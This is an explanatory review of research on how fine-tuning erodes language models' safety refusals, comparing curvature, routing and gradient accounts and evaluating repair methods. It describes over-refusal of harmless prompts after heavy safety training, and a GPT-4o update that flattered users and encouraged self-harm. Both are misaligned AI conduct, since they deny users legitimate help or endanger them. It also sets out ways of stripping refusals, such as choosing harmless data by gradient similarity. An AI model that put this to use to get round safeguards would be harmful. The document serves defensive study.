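loss of safety ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

- θ (theta) is the list of all the model's weights, and Δθ is the change in each of them.
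- F, the Fisher information matrix, is a table with one row and one column per weight. Its entries measure how strongly small changes to the weights, singly and in pairs, alter the probabilities the model gives to its safe replies.
- The raised T means that the first Δθ is written as a row, so that the product comes out as a single number.

"Loss of safety" here means how far the model's replies to harmful requests have drifted from the original model's, measured as a KL divergence. This is different from the refusal rate, though a large enough drift will lower that too. The formula has no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum at the original model, where its gradient is zero.

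Suppose F has 100 in the first diagonal cell, 1 in the second and 0 elsewhere. Changing the first weight by 0.1 does ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 units of damage. The same change to the second weight does only 0.005, and that weight would have to change by 1.0 to do as much damage as the first. If refusal is unusually easy to disturb, F should have steeper directions for refusal than for the model's other abilities, or fine-tuning should move the weights along the steep directions unusually often.

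### A small share of the weights, and a basin

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90%, as measured by phrase matching.

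The models' average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Guessing would score about 37% on those tests, so a model near 50% had lost more than a third of its accuracy above chance. When the researchers instead removed the weights most important for refusal, including those the models also used for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a small set of weights of its own and on many that the model also needs for other tasks.

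Freezing those weights gave refusal only limited protection. Wei and colleagues froze increasing numbers of the weights that mattered most for safety, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca examples. With two-thirds of the weights frozen, attack success was 23% after ten examples, compared with 53% without freezing. After 50 examples, it was 85%, compared with 91%. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment with frozen layers, training still disturbed refusal by changing the parts of the model that weren't frozen.

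In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Small changes left refusal intact, but past a certain size, refusal collapsed almost at once. Scores on general tests declined gradually from the start. The researchers call the region where refusal holds a "safety basin", and they found wider basins in larger models.

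Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the models out of the basin. Ten examples raised attack success on 520 harmful requests from less than 3% to 85% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 89% for Vicuna-7B. When Peng and colleagues trained on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, the models stayed inside the basin and attack success was about 1% or less.

The abrupt change from refusal to compliance may partly come from how the experiment counted refusals. The models always chose the most probable token. If the probability of opening with a refusal fell steadily from 99% to 51%, the model would refuse every time, but at 49% it could comply. A gradual change in probability would then look abrupt. This can't fully explain the result, because most requests would still have to reach that point at about the same distance.

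Mapping a basin with random changes also gives us little information about how far fine-tuning can safely go, because training doesn't move the weights at random, and the effect on safety depends on the direction of the move as well as its distance. *AsFT* reports that moving a model's weights along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions preserved safety, while harmful changes tended to run at right angles to that line.

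### How training could bend toward the steep directions

Fine-tuning on mathematics problems often harms safety behavior, and Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. The harm is surprising if only a few directions are steep, because random changes should mostly miss them. In a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 steep directions, on average only one eight-millionth of a random change's squared length would lie in the steep directions. There is no obvious reason for fine-tuning on mathematics to do more harm than a random change.

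The theory has three conditions: safety depends on a few steep directions, training on the new task at first moves the weights almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the new task's loss landscape then bends the weights' path toward those directions.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose safety depends only on the first weight, with a curvature of 100. The new task at first pushes only the second weight, which moves a distance *t* in time *t*. But suppose the further the second weight has moved, the harder the task pushes on the first. The first weight then moves by about *t*²/2:

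| Training time | Change in second weight | Change in first weight | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | ½ × 100 × 0.005² = 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | ½ × 100 × 0.02² = 0.02 |

Doubling the time multiplies the first weight's change by 4 and the loss of safety by 16. In general, movement into the steep directions grows with *t*², and the loss grows with the square of that movement, so the loss grows with *t*⁴. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, so the real loss could be larger. Under this law, safety would hardly change at first and then fail quickly, even without any sudden event in training.

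The proof assumes that the original model is already perfect at the safety behavior in question, though the authors say weaker conditions would do. It treats training as smooth, continuous movement downhill, and it covers only a short period at the start. If training has even a slight initial push into the steep directions, the bound on the movement becomes

movement ≥ (γ/2)*t*² − ε*t* − (terms of order *t*³)

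where γ (gamma) is the strength of the bending and ε (epsilon) is the largest initial push that the conditions allow. This says nothing until *t* is greater than 2ε/γ, and it stops being reliable once the last terms become large.

The fourth-power law also requires the error in the original approximation to be small or to cancel out. This error can grow with the cube of the total weight change. Since that change is roughly proportional to *t*, the error can be of order *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small.

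Springer and colleagues tested only some of the theory. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, they found that a few directions did account for most of the curvature for safe replies. They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, a simplified version of ½ΔθᵀFΔθ that uses the actual weight change. When training could change all the weights, higher scores generally went with more harmful replies, except for one set of Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harm.

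The paper did not test whether harm grew with the fourth power of time. It also did not measure the bending, because it says this would take too much computation. It calls the loss of safety structurally inevitable under its conditions, but those conditions evidently don't always hold. The original Llama scored 1.11 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, and it scored 1.10 after each of two separate LoRA training runs, one on dialogue summaries and one on mathematics problems.

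### Safety training made the landscape flatter

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a different account in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They started with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as released, and made versions of each with extra refusal training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned all of these models on Alpaca and used a model judge to measure attack success on Qi, Zeng and colleagues' 330 requests. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

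| Model | Attack success before | After 100 examples, all weights trained | After 100 examples, LoRA | After 5,000 examples, LoRA | General knowledge, before → after 100 examples, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 69% → 55% |
| Llama, 256 refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% | 66% → 52% |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63% → 47% |
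| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74% → 70% |
| Qwen, 256 refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% | 74% → 71% |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 74% → 69% |

Training on one hundred harmless examples greatly weakened refusal when it could change every weight. With LoRA, however, three of the six models fulfilled 2.5% or less of harmful requests, and both of the released models fulfilled slightly fewer than before. General knowledge also declined more than the paper's description of mild degradation suggests, at least in Llama, whose MMLU score fell from 69% to 55%. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and Llama lost almost a third of its accuracy above that level.

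Guo and colleagues then found that extra refusal training had flattened the landscape for refusals, reducing the curvature in the steepest direction by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but the curvature in one part of the last layer rose to 11.2 times its previous value. They ran the same test on a model trained to answer science questions, measuring the curvature for correct answers, and in the same part of the last layer it rose to only 1.2 times its previous value.

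This fits poorly with a simple version of the fragility explanation. According to the formula, the same weight change should do about 100 times less damage in a landscape 100 times flatter. But in Llama, the version with 10,000 extra refusals still reached 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the released model, and in Qwen the extra training didn't help at all. Either the fine-tuning moved the weights well beyond the region where the formula holds, or the measured curvature is a poor predictor of how easily refusal breaks.

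The second possibility is plausible because the paper's curvature estimate depends on how strongly the probability of each refusal responds to the weights, and that response shrinks as the probability nears 100%. In the simplest case, the estimated curvature is proportional to (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of the refusal, so raising *p* from 90% to 99% reduces it by a factor of 100. The flattening may therefore mostly mean that refusals had become very probable, and the steepening that fine-tuning had made them less probable. This wouldn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter, so the location of the change may still be informative.

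Another problem is that Guo and colleagues measured the steeper last layer after fine-tuning had already broken refusal. The steepness may make the model more sensitive to further training, but it can't explain why the first hundred examples did so much harm.

### The routing account

Guo and colleagues think safety training mainly controls routing, the step that connects detecting a harmful request to refusing it. In their view, harmless fine-tuning breaks this connection in the last layers but leaves most of the detection intact, which agrees with the evidence that harm recognition often survives.

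To test this, they calculated which first word the model would be most likely to output if it stopped computing at each layer. In the safety-trained Llama, refusal words overtook compliance words in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and further.

They then swapped activations between the two models, as Lee and colleagues had done, but only those from which the model computes the first word of its reply. The effect was larger at later layers. At the last layer, putting the safety-trained model's activations into the other model restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance, and the reverse swap removed the safety-trained model's preference for refusing.

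That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model does almost nothing after the last layer except convert the activations into word probabilities. Replacing those activations is nearly the same as replacing the model's choice of first word, so it would close most of the gap wherever the fault lay.

Lee and colleagues' experiment on the same Llama model suggests that the damage is earlier in the network, since restoring the activations at layer 15 of 32 brought back most refusals. If the last layers were broken, this shouldn't have helped so much. However, Lee and colleagues replaced the activations for every token, and they had trained their models on harmful examples. Harmless data may disrupt refusal at a different point in the network.

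Refusal was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 refusals returned attack success to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough. Guo and colleagues also began the model's replies with an apology, without any retraining. This cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model trained with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained with 10,000.

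Rapid recovery fits the routing account, since ten examples could hardly teach a model to recognize every kind of harm from scratch. The apology is weaker evidence because, in Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiments, a supplied refusal also stopped nearly all harmful output from pretrained models with no safety training. Its effect therefore doesn't show whether anything from safety training survived. Ten refusals might restore the model's old distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or they might just make it refuse more. Testing the recovered models on harmless requests that sound harmful would help distinguish these possibilities.

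### Which harmless data does the damage?

The main rival to these accounts is gradient similarity. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the error on an example rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. For one small step on a harmless example:

fall in error on harmful answers ≈ step size × (harmless gradient · harmful gradient)

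The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the gradients were (2, 1) and (3, −1), the dot product would be 6 − 1 = 5, so training on the harmless example would also make harmful answers more likely. If they were (2, 1) and (−1, 2), the dot product would be −2 + 2 = 0, and the training step would have almost no effect on the probability of harmful answers.

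He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to find harmless examples that break safety. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 13%. The 100 examples whose gradients best matched those of harmful examples gave 66.5%, about the same as 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). Matching activations instead of gradients gave 71%. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or math problems.

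The harmful examples used for comparison all involved illegal activities, while the test requests covered a wider range of harm. The match therefore seems to reflect something that harmful answers in different categories share, possibly including their format. For example, instructions for baking bread and for committing fraud can both be written as numbered lists of steps.

However, similarity to harmful examples didn't reliably predict damage by itself. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by how well their gradients matched those of the harmful examples, the bottom 100 did slightly more damage than the top 100 (53.1% against 46.6%). The ranking worked only when it also took into account how poorly an example matched safe replies to the same requests, which brought the figure for the bottom 100 down to 3.8%.

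Guo and colleagues dispute that gradients are the main cause. They describe random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples as doing comparable damage, where "conflict" means that an example's gradient works against safety. But in their results, low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, although attack success never fell below 52%. Under one ranking method, attack success against the Llama with 256 extra refusals was 54.2% after training on low-conflict examples and 83.0% after training on random ones.

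The two papers disagree less than they seem to. He and colleagues' random examples did little harm, so selecting more damaging ones could make a large difference. Guo and colleagues' random examples had already removed most refusals, so selection could add much less harm. Guo and colleagues' first ranking method also compared examples only with harmful data, an approach He and colleagues found unreliable. Selecting harmless data by gradient similarity can clearly make it more dangerous, but some training runs do a lot of damage without such selection.

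### How much depends on the training settings?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage fine-tuning does to safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. Attack success, measured by phrase matching, was 16.0% with standard settings and 4.6% with settings that made the updates smaller or smoother. The model's instruction-following score rose slightly, so it hadn't stayed safe by learning less.

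They also kept a running average of the weights, starting from the original model's, to hold the model closer to its starting point. Attack success fell to 2.7% for Llama-2, and from 63.5% to 3.1% for Qwen2.5-3B. One possible reason, given in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), is that one large update can push a model over a sharp edge of the basin that many small updates might never cross.

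The improvement was smaller when the harmful requests came with a jailbreak. Better settings lowered attack success in the Llama model from 57.5% to 48.9%, and the running average lowered it to 37.3%. Attack success also depended on the data. Fine-tuning on ORCA, another set of ordinary instructions, left it at 0.2% or less without any special settings.

Kim and colleagues do find that safety is more delicate than general ability. When they added random noise to a model's weights, its refusals disappeared while its usefulness score was still declining slowly. So their disagreement with Springer and colleagues is about whether the damage is avoidable. If curvature always bends training into the steep directions, gentler settings should only delay the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues' LoRA results fit that prediction fairly well, since attack success in the released Llama was 2.4% after 100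 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. But Kim and colleagues' models stayed mostly safe after training on about 15,000 examples, which fits better with avoidable damage.

### Do these studies measure the same landscape?

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the other research. It compares the loss landscapes of Llama-3-8B before and after harmless fine-tuning, and finds that the landscape for harmful content changed by only 1.46%, compared with 20.37% for general data. It concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior aside without erasing it. Yet harmless fine-tuning raised the harmful response rate of a very similar model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.4% to 25.5%.

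The landscape's "height" was the error in predicting harmful text, not the probability of a refusal. A model can predict the words of a dangerous request equally well before and after it stops refusing. The percentage comes from a correlation between the two patterns of curvature, which ignores overall scale. If every part of the landscape became exactly 11 times as steep, the measured change would be 0%.

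| Study | What "height" means | Where the researchers looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Share of harmful requests not refused | Random directions | Flat, then a sharp edge |
| Springer and colleagues | Drift in the probability of safe replies | Steepest directions | A few directions dominate |
| Guo and colleagues | Drift in the probability of refusals | Steepest direction in each part of each layer | Flatter after safety training, then steeper in the last layer |
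| Bach and colleagues | Error in predicting harmful text | Two chosen directions | Pattern nearly unchanged |

Most of the apparent contradictions come from these differences. A landscape can be flat in random directions but steep in a few special ones, and the pattern for harmful text can stay the same while refusals become less likely. But Springer and Guo measured nearly the same thing and still disagree on an important point. Springer's theory assumes that a safety-trained model starts in a steep part of the landscape, whereas Guo found that safety training made the landscape around the model much flatter. Measuring both the curvature and the path of the weights in one model, at many points during training, would help settle this disagreement and test the fourth-power law.

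### Erosion or a targeted switch?

Fragility is a good explanation for the accidental loss of refusal during harmless fine-tuning. It works less well for the one-prompt experiment, where the reward directly favored harmful compliance. From the first step, that training pushed the model along the directions that refusal depends on, rather than drifting into them. Springer and colleagues treat this as a separate, simpler case, in which the loss of safety grows with the square of training time. Steep curvature could help explain why so little training was enough, but the reward determined the direction of the change.

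The side effects also differ. After one-prompt training, GPT-OSS-20B had a 93% attack success rate and scored slightly better on four of six general tests. Guo and colleagues' Llama had a 75% attack success rate and scored 14 points lower on general knowledge. The models and methods are too different for a close comparison, but the first result looks much more like a change specific to safety behavior than like general degradation.

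Fluent, coherent compliance doesn't prove that the change was targeted, though. The model could already answer, so it will often answer fluently even if its refusals eroded by accident. Peng and colleagues' models still wrote fluent text after random changes had taken them out of the basin. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that common safety training methods change some of a model's weights only minimally, so a small change may well be enough to remove the behavior they add.

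Refusal often survives further training, which is the stronger evidence against fragility as a general explanation. It survived in two larger models that Antonelli and colleagues retrained on the text of a request alone, and in GPT-4o after training on insecure code. Mushtaq and colleagues' Mistral model lost nearly all its cybersecurity refusals but hardly any of its refusals of toxic requests. If any disturbance were enough to break refusal, refusal should have failed in all these cases.

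The formula also doesn't describe how the damage spreads. Each harm category has its own F, because different weights may matter for refusing malware and for refusing fake news. Training on fake news will damage refusals of malware only if it moves the weights in directions that are steep for both. Fragility alone therefore explains only why a small push has a large effect, and explaining a broad change also requires something like the shared core of refusal. None of these landscape studies measured how much the steep directions overlap by computing them separately for each category, then training on one category and seeing which others fail.

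## Can a developer keep the change narrow, or undo it?

A hospital may want a model that answers medical questions the original model refused, but still refuses to write malware. A bank may want better financial answers with no change in refusals. Researchers have tried several ways to fine-tune models this narrowly. Each is based on an idea about why refusal fails, so its results are also some evidence for or against that idea.

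### Safety training spreads too

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned three pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Adding a few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the data, made the models' answers to harmful requests much less harmful without lowering their scores on general tests.

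Larger numbers of safety examples caused over-refusal. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA treated more than half of 50 harmless prompts as unsafe, including questions like where to shoot a photo. In the toy formula, this looks like a lower *b*, meaning the model needs less evidence of harm before it refuses.

The safety examples covered many kinds of harm, so we can't tell from them whether refusals in one category carry over to another. But the form of the request mattered. Models that had learned to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models that had learned to refuse instructions. Askin and colleagues found a similar limit for misalignment, which spread less easily to new tasks than to new subjects.

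*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example brought fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models back to roughly their original attack success rates, even after training on large amounts of malicious data. One example can't cover every kind of harm, so its effect must have spread, much as the fake-news prompt's did. Guo and colleagues' models also needed only a few refusals to recover from harmless fine-tuning.

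This is consistent with refusal having a shared core that training can weaken or strengthen as a whole. However, these models had all learned to refuse before, and one example may be enough to restore refusal but not to teach it from scratch. The repaired models kept their task performance, but that doesn't measure whether they began refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found refusals particularly effective as safety examples but did not establish why.

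### Adding refusals from the affected topics

When Mushtaq and colleagues trained models to stop refusing "safety" requests, refusals fell on other topics too. They tried to limit this by repeating the training with some refusals from the other topics and harmless Alpaca instructions mixed in. They tried this with two kinds of training, one that made refusals less probable and one that taught the model harmful answers. The table gives Mistral-7B's refusal rates at the best of three mixing ratios.

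| Requests | Original | Refusals made less probable | Same, with added refusals | Trained on harmful answers | Same, with added refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94% | 37% | 41% | 26% | 28% |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 69.5% | 17% | 99% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 45% | 96% |
| Medical and legal advice | 46% | 17% | 26% | 30% | 53% |
| Privacy | 28% | 9.5% | 18% | 17% | 43% |
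| Harmless prompts (XSTest) | 42% | 34.5% | 38% | 17% | 11.5% |

Under the first kind of training, cybersecurity refusals returned fully, but bias refusals recovered less than a third of what they had lost. The second kind came close to a narrow change. The model still complied with most safety requests, but it refused about as many bias requests as before and more cybersecurity and privacy requests. It also refused far fewer harmless prompts than the original model, so it hadn't just become more cautious about everything.

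Qwen-7B recovered only partly. After training on harmful answers with added refusals, it refused 85% of bias requests, down from 100% originally, and 75% of cybersecurity requests, down from 93%. Its general knowledge score fell from 72% to 63%, though most of that drop also occurred without the added refusals.

These results support the inductive-bias account. The added refusals penalized complying with everything, so training favored a model that distinguished between the topics, as Soligo and colleagues' KL penalty did for bad medical advice. The results are also evidence against a single switch that controls every refusal, since the refusal rate stayed low on one topic while it recovered on others.

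But the researchers tested the model on the same topics that the added refusals covered. The model might have learned to protect each topic separately, which could leave overlooked topics exposed. Dubiński and colleagues' poisoned fish recipes left a similar gap.

### Holding the refusal direction in place

If refusal fails because fine-tuning disturbs a shared signal, protecting that signal should prevent the failure. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction in three models during fine-tuning and found that it drifted, fastest at the start. They added a penalty to the training loss:

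total loss = task loss + α × (change in projection onto the original refusal direction)

If fine-tuning reduced the projection of a token's activations onto the refusal direction from 3 to 1, the penalty for that token at that layer would be 2α. Changes at right angles to the refusal direction aren't penalized, so the model can still use other directions to learn its task.

The training data was about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca instructions. Du and colleagues measured attack success by phrase matching and averaged it over plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

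| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early, then none | Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6% | 61% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 71% | 63% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 19% | 69% | 36% | 34% | 18% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in all these runs. Keeping the strong penalty on throughout training lowered accuracy, so Du and colleagues used it only early on. That early stage adds about four extra passes through the data for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen2.

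In Llama-2, both parts of the remedy seem to help. The safety examples alone gave 35%, the early penalty alone 20%, and the two together 13%. The evidence for the penalty is weaker in Llama-3, where the light version had very little effect. A rival method that doesn't target the refusal direction reached 11% there with the same safety examples, so the examples may account for most of the improvement.

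*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) protects several refusal directions at once. It freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to the activations, penalizing the part of each edit that lies along those directions. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on ten harmful examples. Attack success on AdvBench was 69% to 74% with LoRA and at most 2% with RefusalGuard.

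RefusalGuard also helped when the training data was harmless. After training on medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 35% with LoRA and 4% with RefusalGuard. Its medical accuracy was 79.2% with LoRA and 77.5% with RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard lowered task performance more in the runs with harmful examples, where Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored 9 to 10 points lower on mathematics than with LoRA.

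RefusalGuard looks much less effective on the paper's harm ratings than on its attack success rates. After training on the ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B with RefusalGuard refused 99% of AdvBench requests, yet 21% of its replies received the top harm rating or close to it, compared with 67% with LoRA. Either some replies counted as refusals contained harmful material, or the judge rated real refusals as harmful. The same figure for the original model would help show which explanation is right, but the tables don't include it.

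One comparison isolates the effect of the penalty by making the same kind of edits to Llama-3.1-8B with and without it. Attack success was 41% without the penalty, 12% with a moderate penalty, and 7% with the strongest. Task performance fell by about one point with the moderate penalty and about three points with the strongest.

This is decent evidence that refusal depends on activations along these directions. It would be stronger if the paper had also shown that a penalty on random directions fails. The ablations vary the number of directions, the layer and the strength of the penalty, but they don't test directions unrelated to refusal. Without that control, which Nadaf ran for the persona subspace, we can't rule out that RefusalGuard works partly by limiting how much the model changes overall.

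These methods may also fail against more harmful data, as freezing layers did in Lee and colleagues' experiments when the training data included 100 harmful examples. RefusalGuard's runs with harmful data used only ten such examples. When Du and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into Llama-2's training data, attacks still succeeded 40% of the time with the strong early penalty. Adding safety examples lowered that to 15%. The safety metrics in the last two papers don't include over-refusal.

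### Making harmful examples count for less

A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data may receive harmful examples without knowing it. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) weakens the influence of such examples in three ways.

First, before any customer data arrives, the company trains the model so that a small step toward harmful answers barely reduces the error on those answers. Second, during fine-tuning, Antibody gives each example a weight that depends on how the model itself sees it. In the simplest setting:

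weight ∝ (probability of the supplied answer) / (probability of a stock refusal)

Suppose a batch contains a math solution that the model assigns four times the probability of a refusal, and a phishing email that it assigns a quarter of the probability of a refusal. The math solution gets 4 / 4.25 ≈ 94% of the weight and the phishing email gets 6%. The initial safety training also includes practice at refusing after a simulated harmful update, so that these example weights stay reliable if later training still does some damage.

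Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, 80% math problems and 20% harmful. A moderation model then checked the replies to 699 malicious prompts.

| Model | Harmful replies, ordinary → Antibody | Math accuracy, ordinary → Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 14.5% → 0.6% | 64.7% → 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.1% → 0.9% | 56.7% → 57.4% |

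The method did worse when the customer's data consisted of general instructions. Llama-2's rate of harmful replies fell only from 39.5% to 24.2%, and its score on the instructions fell by about three points. That run used 100 passes through the data instead of 20, so the type of data may not explain the worse result.

Antibody's first step, on its own, cut Llama-2's harmful replies from 23.9% to 13.0%. This result fits the gradient account better than the fragility explanation, because harmful examples do damage through their gradients and Antibody makes those gradients smaller. The paper describes the step as moving the model to a flat part of the loss landscape, which could suggest the fragility explanation. But "flat" here means that a small downhill step barely lowers the loss, which has more to do with the slope than with the curvature.

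We learn even less from the weighting about why damage spreads, because an example the model doesn't learn from can't cause any change, narrow or broad. We also learn little from these experiments about damage from harmless data, since only 2% of Llama-2's replies were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning on math alone.

### Restoring refusal afterward

Many developers start from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, presented SPECTRA, a way to repair such models by directly editing some of their weights. It takes the refusal direction *r* from the original chat model and changes one layer of the fine-tuned model so that

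new output = old output + β*r*

where β depends on how strongly the old output points along *r*, counting only the part that lies in a subspace computed from harmful requests. If that part measured 4 for a harmful request and 0.2 for a harmless one, and the strength setting were 0.5, the edit would add 2 units of the refusal direction to the first and 0.1 to the second.

The tests covered five public fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. The automated jailbreak in the table is a program that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the model complies.

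| Model and field | Attack success, harmful requests in that field | Attack success, automated jailbreak | Change in refusals of ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 29% → 12% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2, law | 17% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5% → 7% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 20% → 5% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 72% → 7% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 |

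SPECTRA worked very well on the Gemma models but only modestly on the financial Llama. Each model's performance in its own field changed little, and the largest loss on a general test was five points, in the financial Gemma. The refusal figures come from 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, which are a much easier test of over-refusal than prompts that only sound harmful. The researchers tuned the strength of the edit separately for each model.

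The method used no safety data about medicine, law or finance, so its success in those fields supports the idea that many topics share a refusal signal. The choice of direction also mattered in a simpler version of the edit on the medical Llama. Adding the original model's direction cut the jailbreak's success rate from 31% to 4%, while adding the fine-tuned model's own direction cut it only to 25%.

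However, the edit compensates for the original fault rather than repairing it. In the medical Llama, the refusal signal at the edited layer was about a quarter weaker than in the original model, and almost none of that loss came from the layer's own weights. Earlier layers were passing on a weaker signal, which SPECTRA amplified.

*HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and uses its activations to generate a small separate classifier, which intercepts harmful prompts and sends them to a refusal. In fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful replies fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. The method would work about equally well whether refusal had failed because of a weaker signal, a new persona or disturbed weights, as long as the activations still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

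So a working remedy is weak evidence for the theory that inspired it. The evidence is stronger if the remedy fails when applied to the wrong target, such as a random direction. SPECTRA's comparison of two directions is a step toward that test, but most of the other remedies have no such comparison.

### What should developers check after fine-tuning?

The most important check is to send the original and fine-tuned models the same harmful requests and compare their refusal rates in each category, including categories absent from the training data. A developer who relaxed refusals on one topic and tested only that topic could easily mistake a general collapse, like the one Kabir and Tiganj found, for the intended change. An overall average can also hide a collapse in one category, as in Mistral's safety run.

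Categories overlap, so a category meant to be absent from the training data can still appear in it. For example, a request for software that steals bank details is about both malware and fraud. To prevent this overlap, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* labeled each training request with every category it fitted, dropped any that also belonged to the test category, and checked the rest by hand. The researchers cleaned the test requests the same way.

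Each category also needs enough requests. If a model's true refusal rate is 80%, the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points with ten requests and about 8 with 100.

The evidence supports several other tests:

- **Different kinds of request.** Bianchi and colleagues' models handled questions and instructions differently, so a test should include both, as well as tasks such as summarizing or giving feedback.
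- **Jailbreaks.** The medical Llama complied with none of 100 plain harmful requests before its repair, but the automated jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time.
- **Harmless requests that sound harmful.** These reveal over-refusal, which a repair can cause.
- **Harmful content as well as refusals.** RefusalGuard's results show how far the two measures can diverge.
- **Harmless questions, some of them in the style of the training data.** These can reveal emergent misalignment, which tests of refusal can miss.

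A developer who receives a fine-tuned model without its training data could also inspect how its weights changed. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) computes a score from these changes. In all four models tested, the score rose with the share of harmful answers in the training data. It stayed much lower when the same harmful prompts were paired with refusals, so it reflects what the model learned to do and not just the topic. A high score would be a good reason to test the model more thoroughly, but harmless data can weaken refusal too, so a model with a low score could still be unsafe.

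## What follows for models whose weights are public?

The remedies for lost refusals work only if whoever fine-tunes the model wants it to keep refusing. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls every fine-tune and can require the remedies. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, including people who want the refusals gone.

### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, block harmful replies with a separate filter and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI could not do the same with GPT-OSS-120B,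 the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model, every existing copy would keep working.

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reports that this used to take time and expertise but has recently become much easier and more popular. Many people who use these models may want nothing more harmful than violent fiction. But since training on a single fake-news prompt can weaken refusal across dozens of harm categories, a model modified for fiction may also help with fraud.

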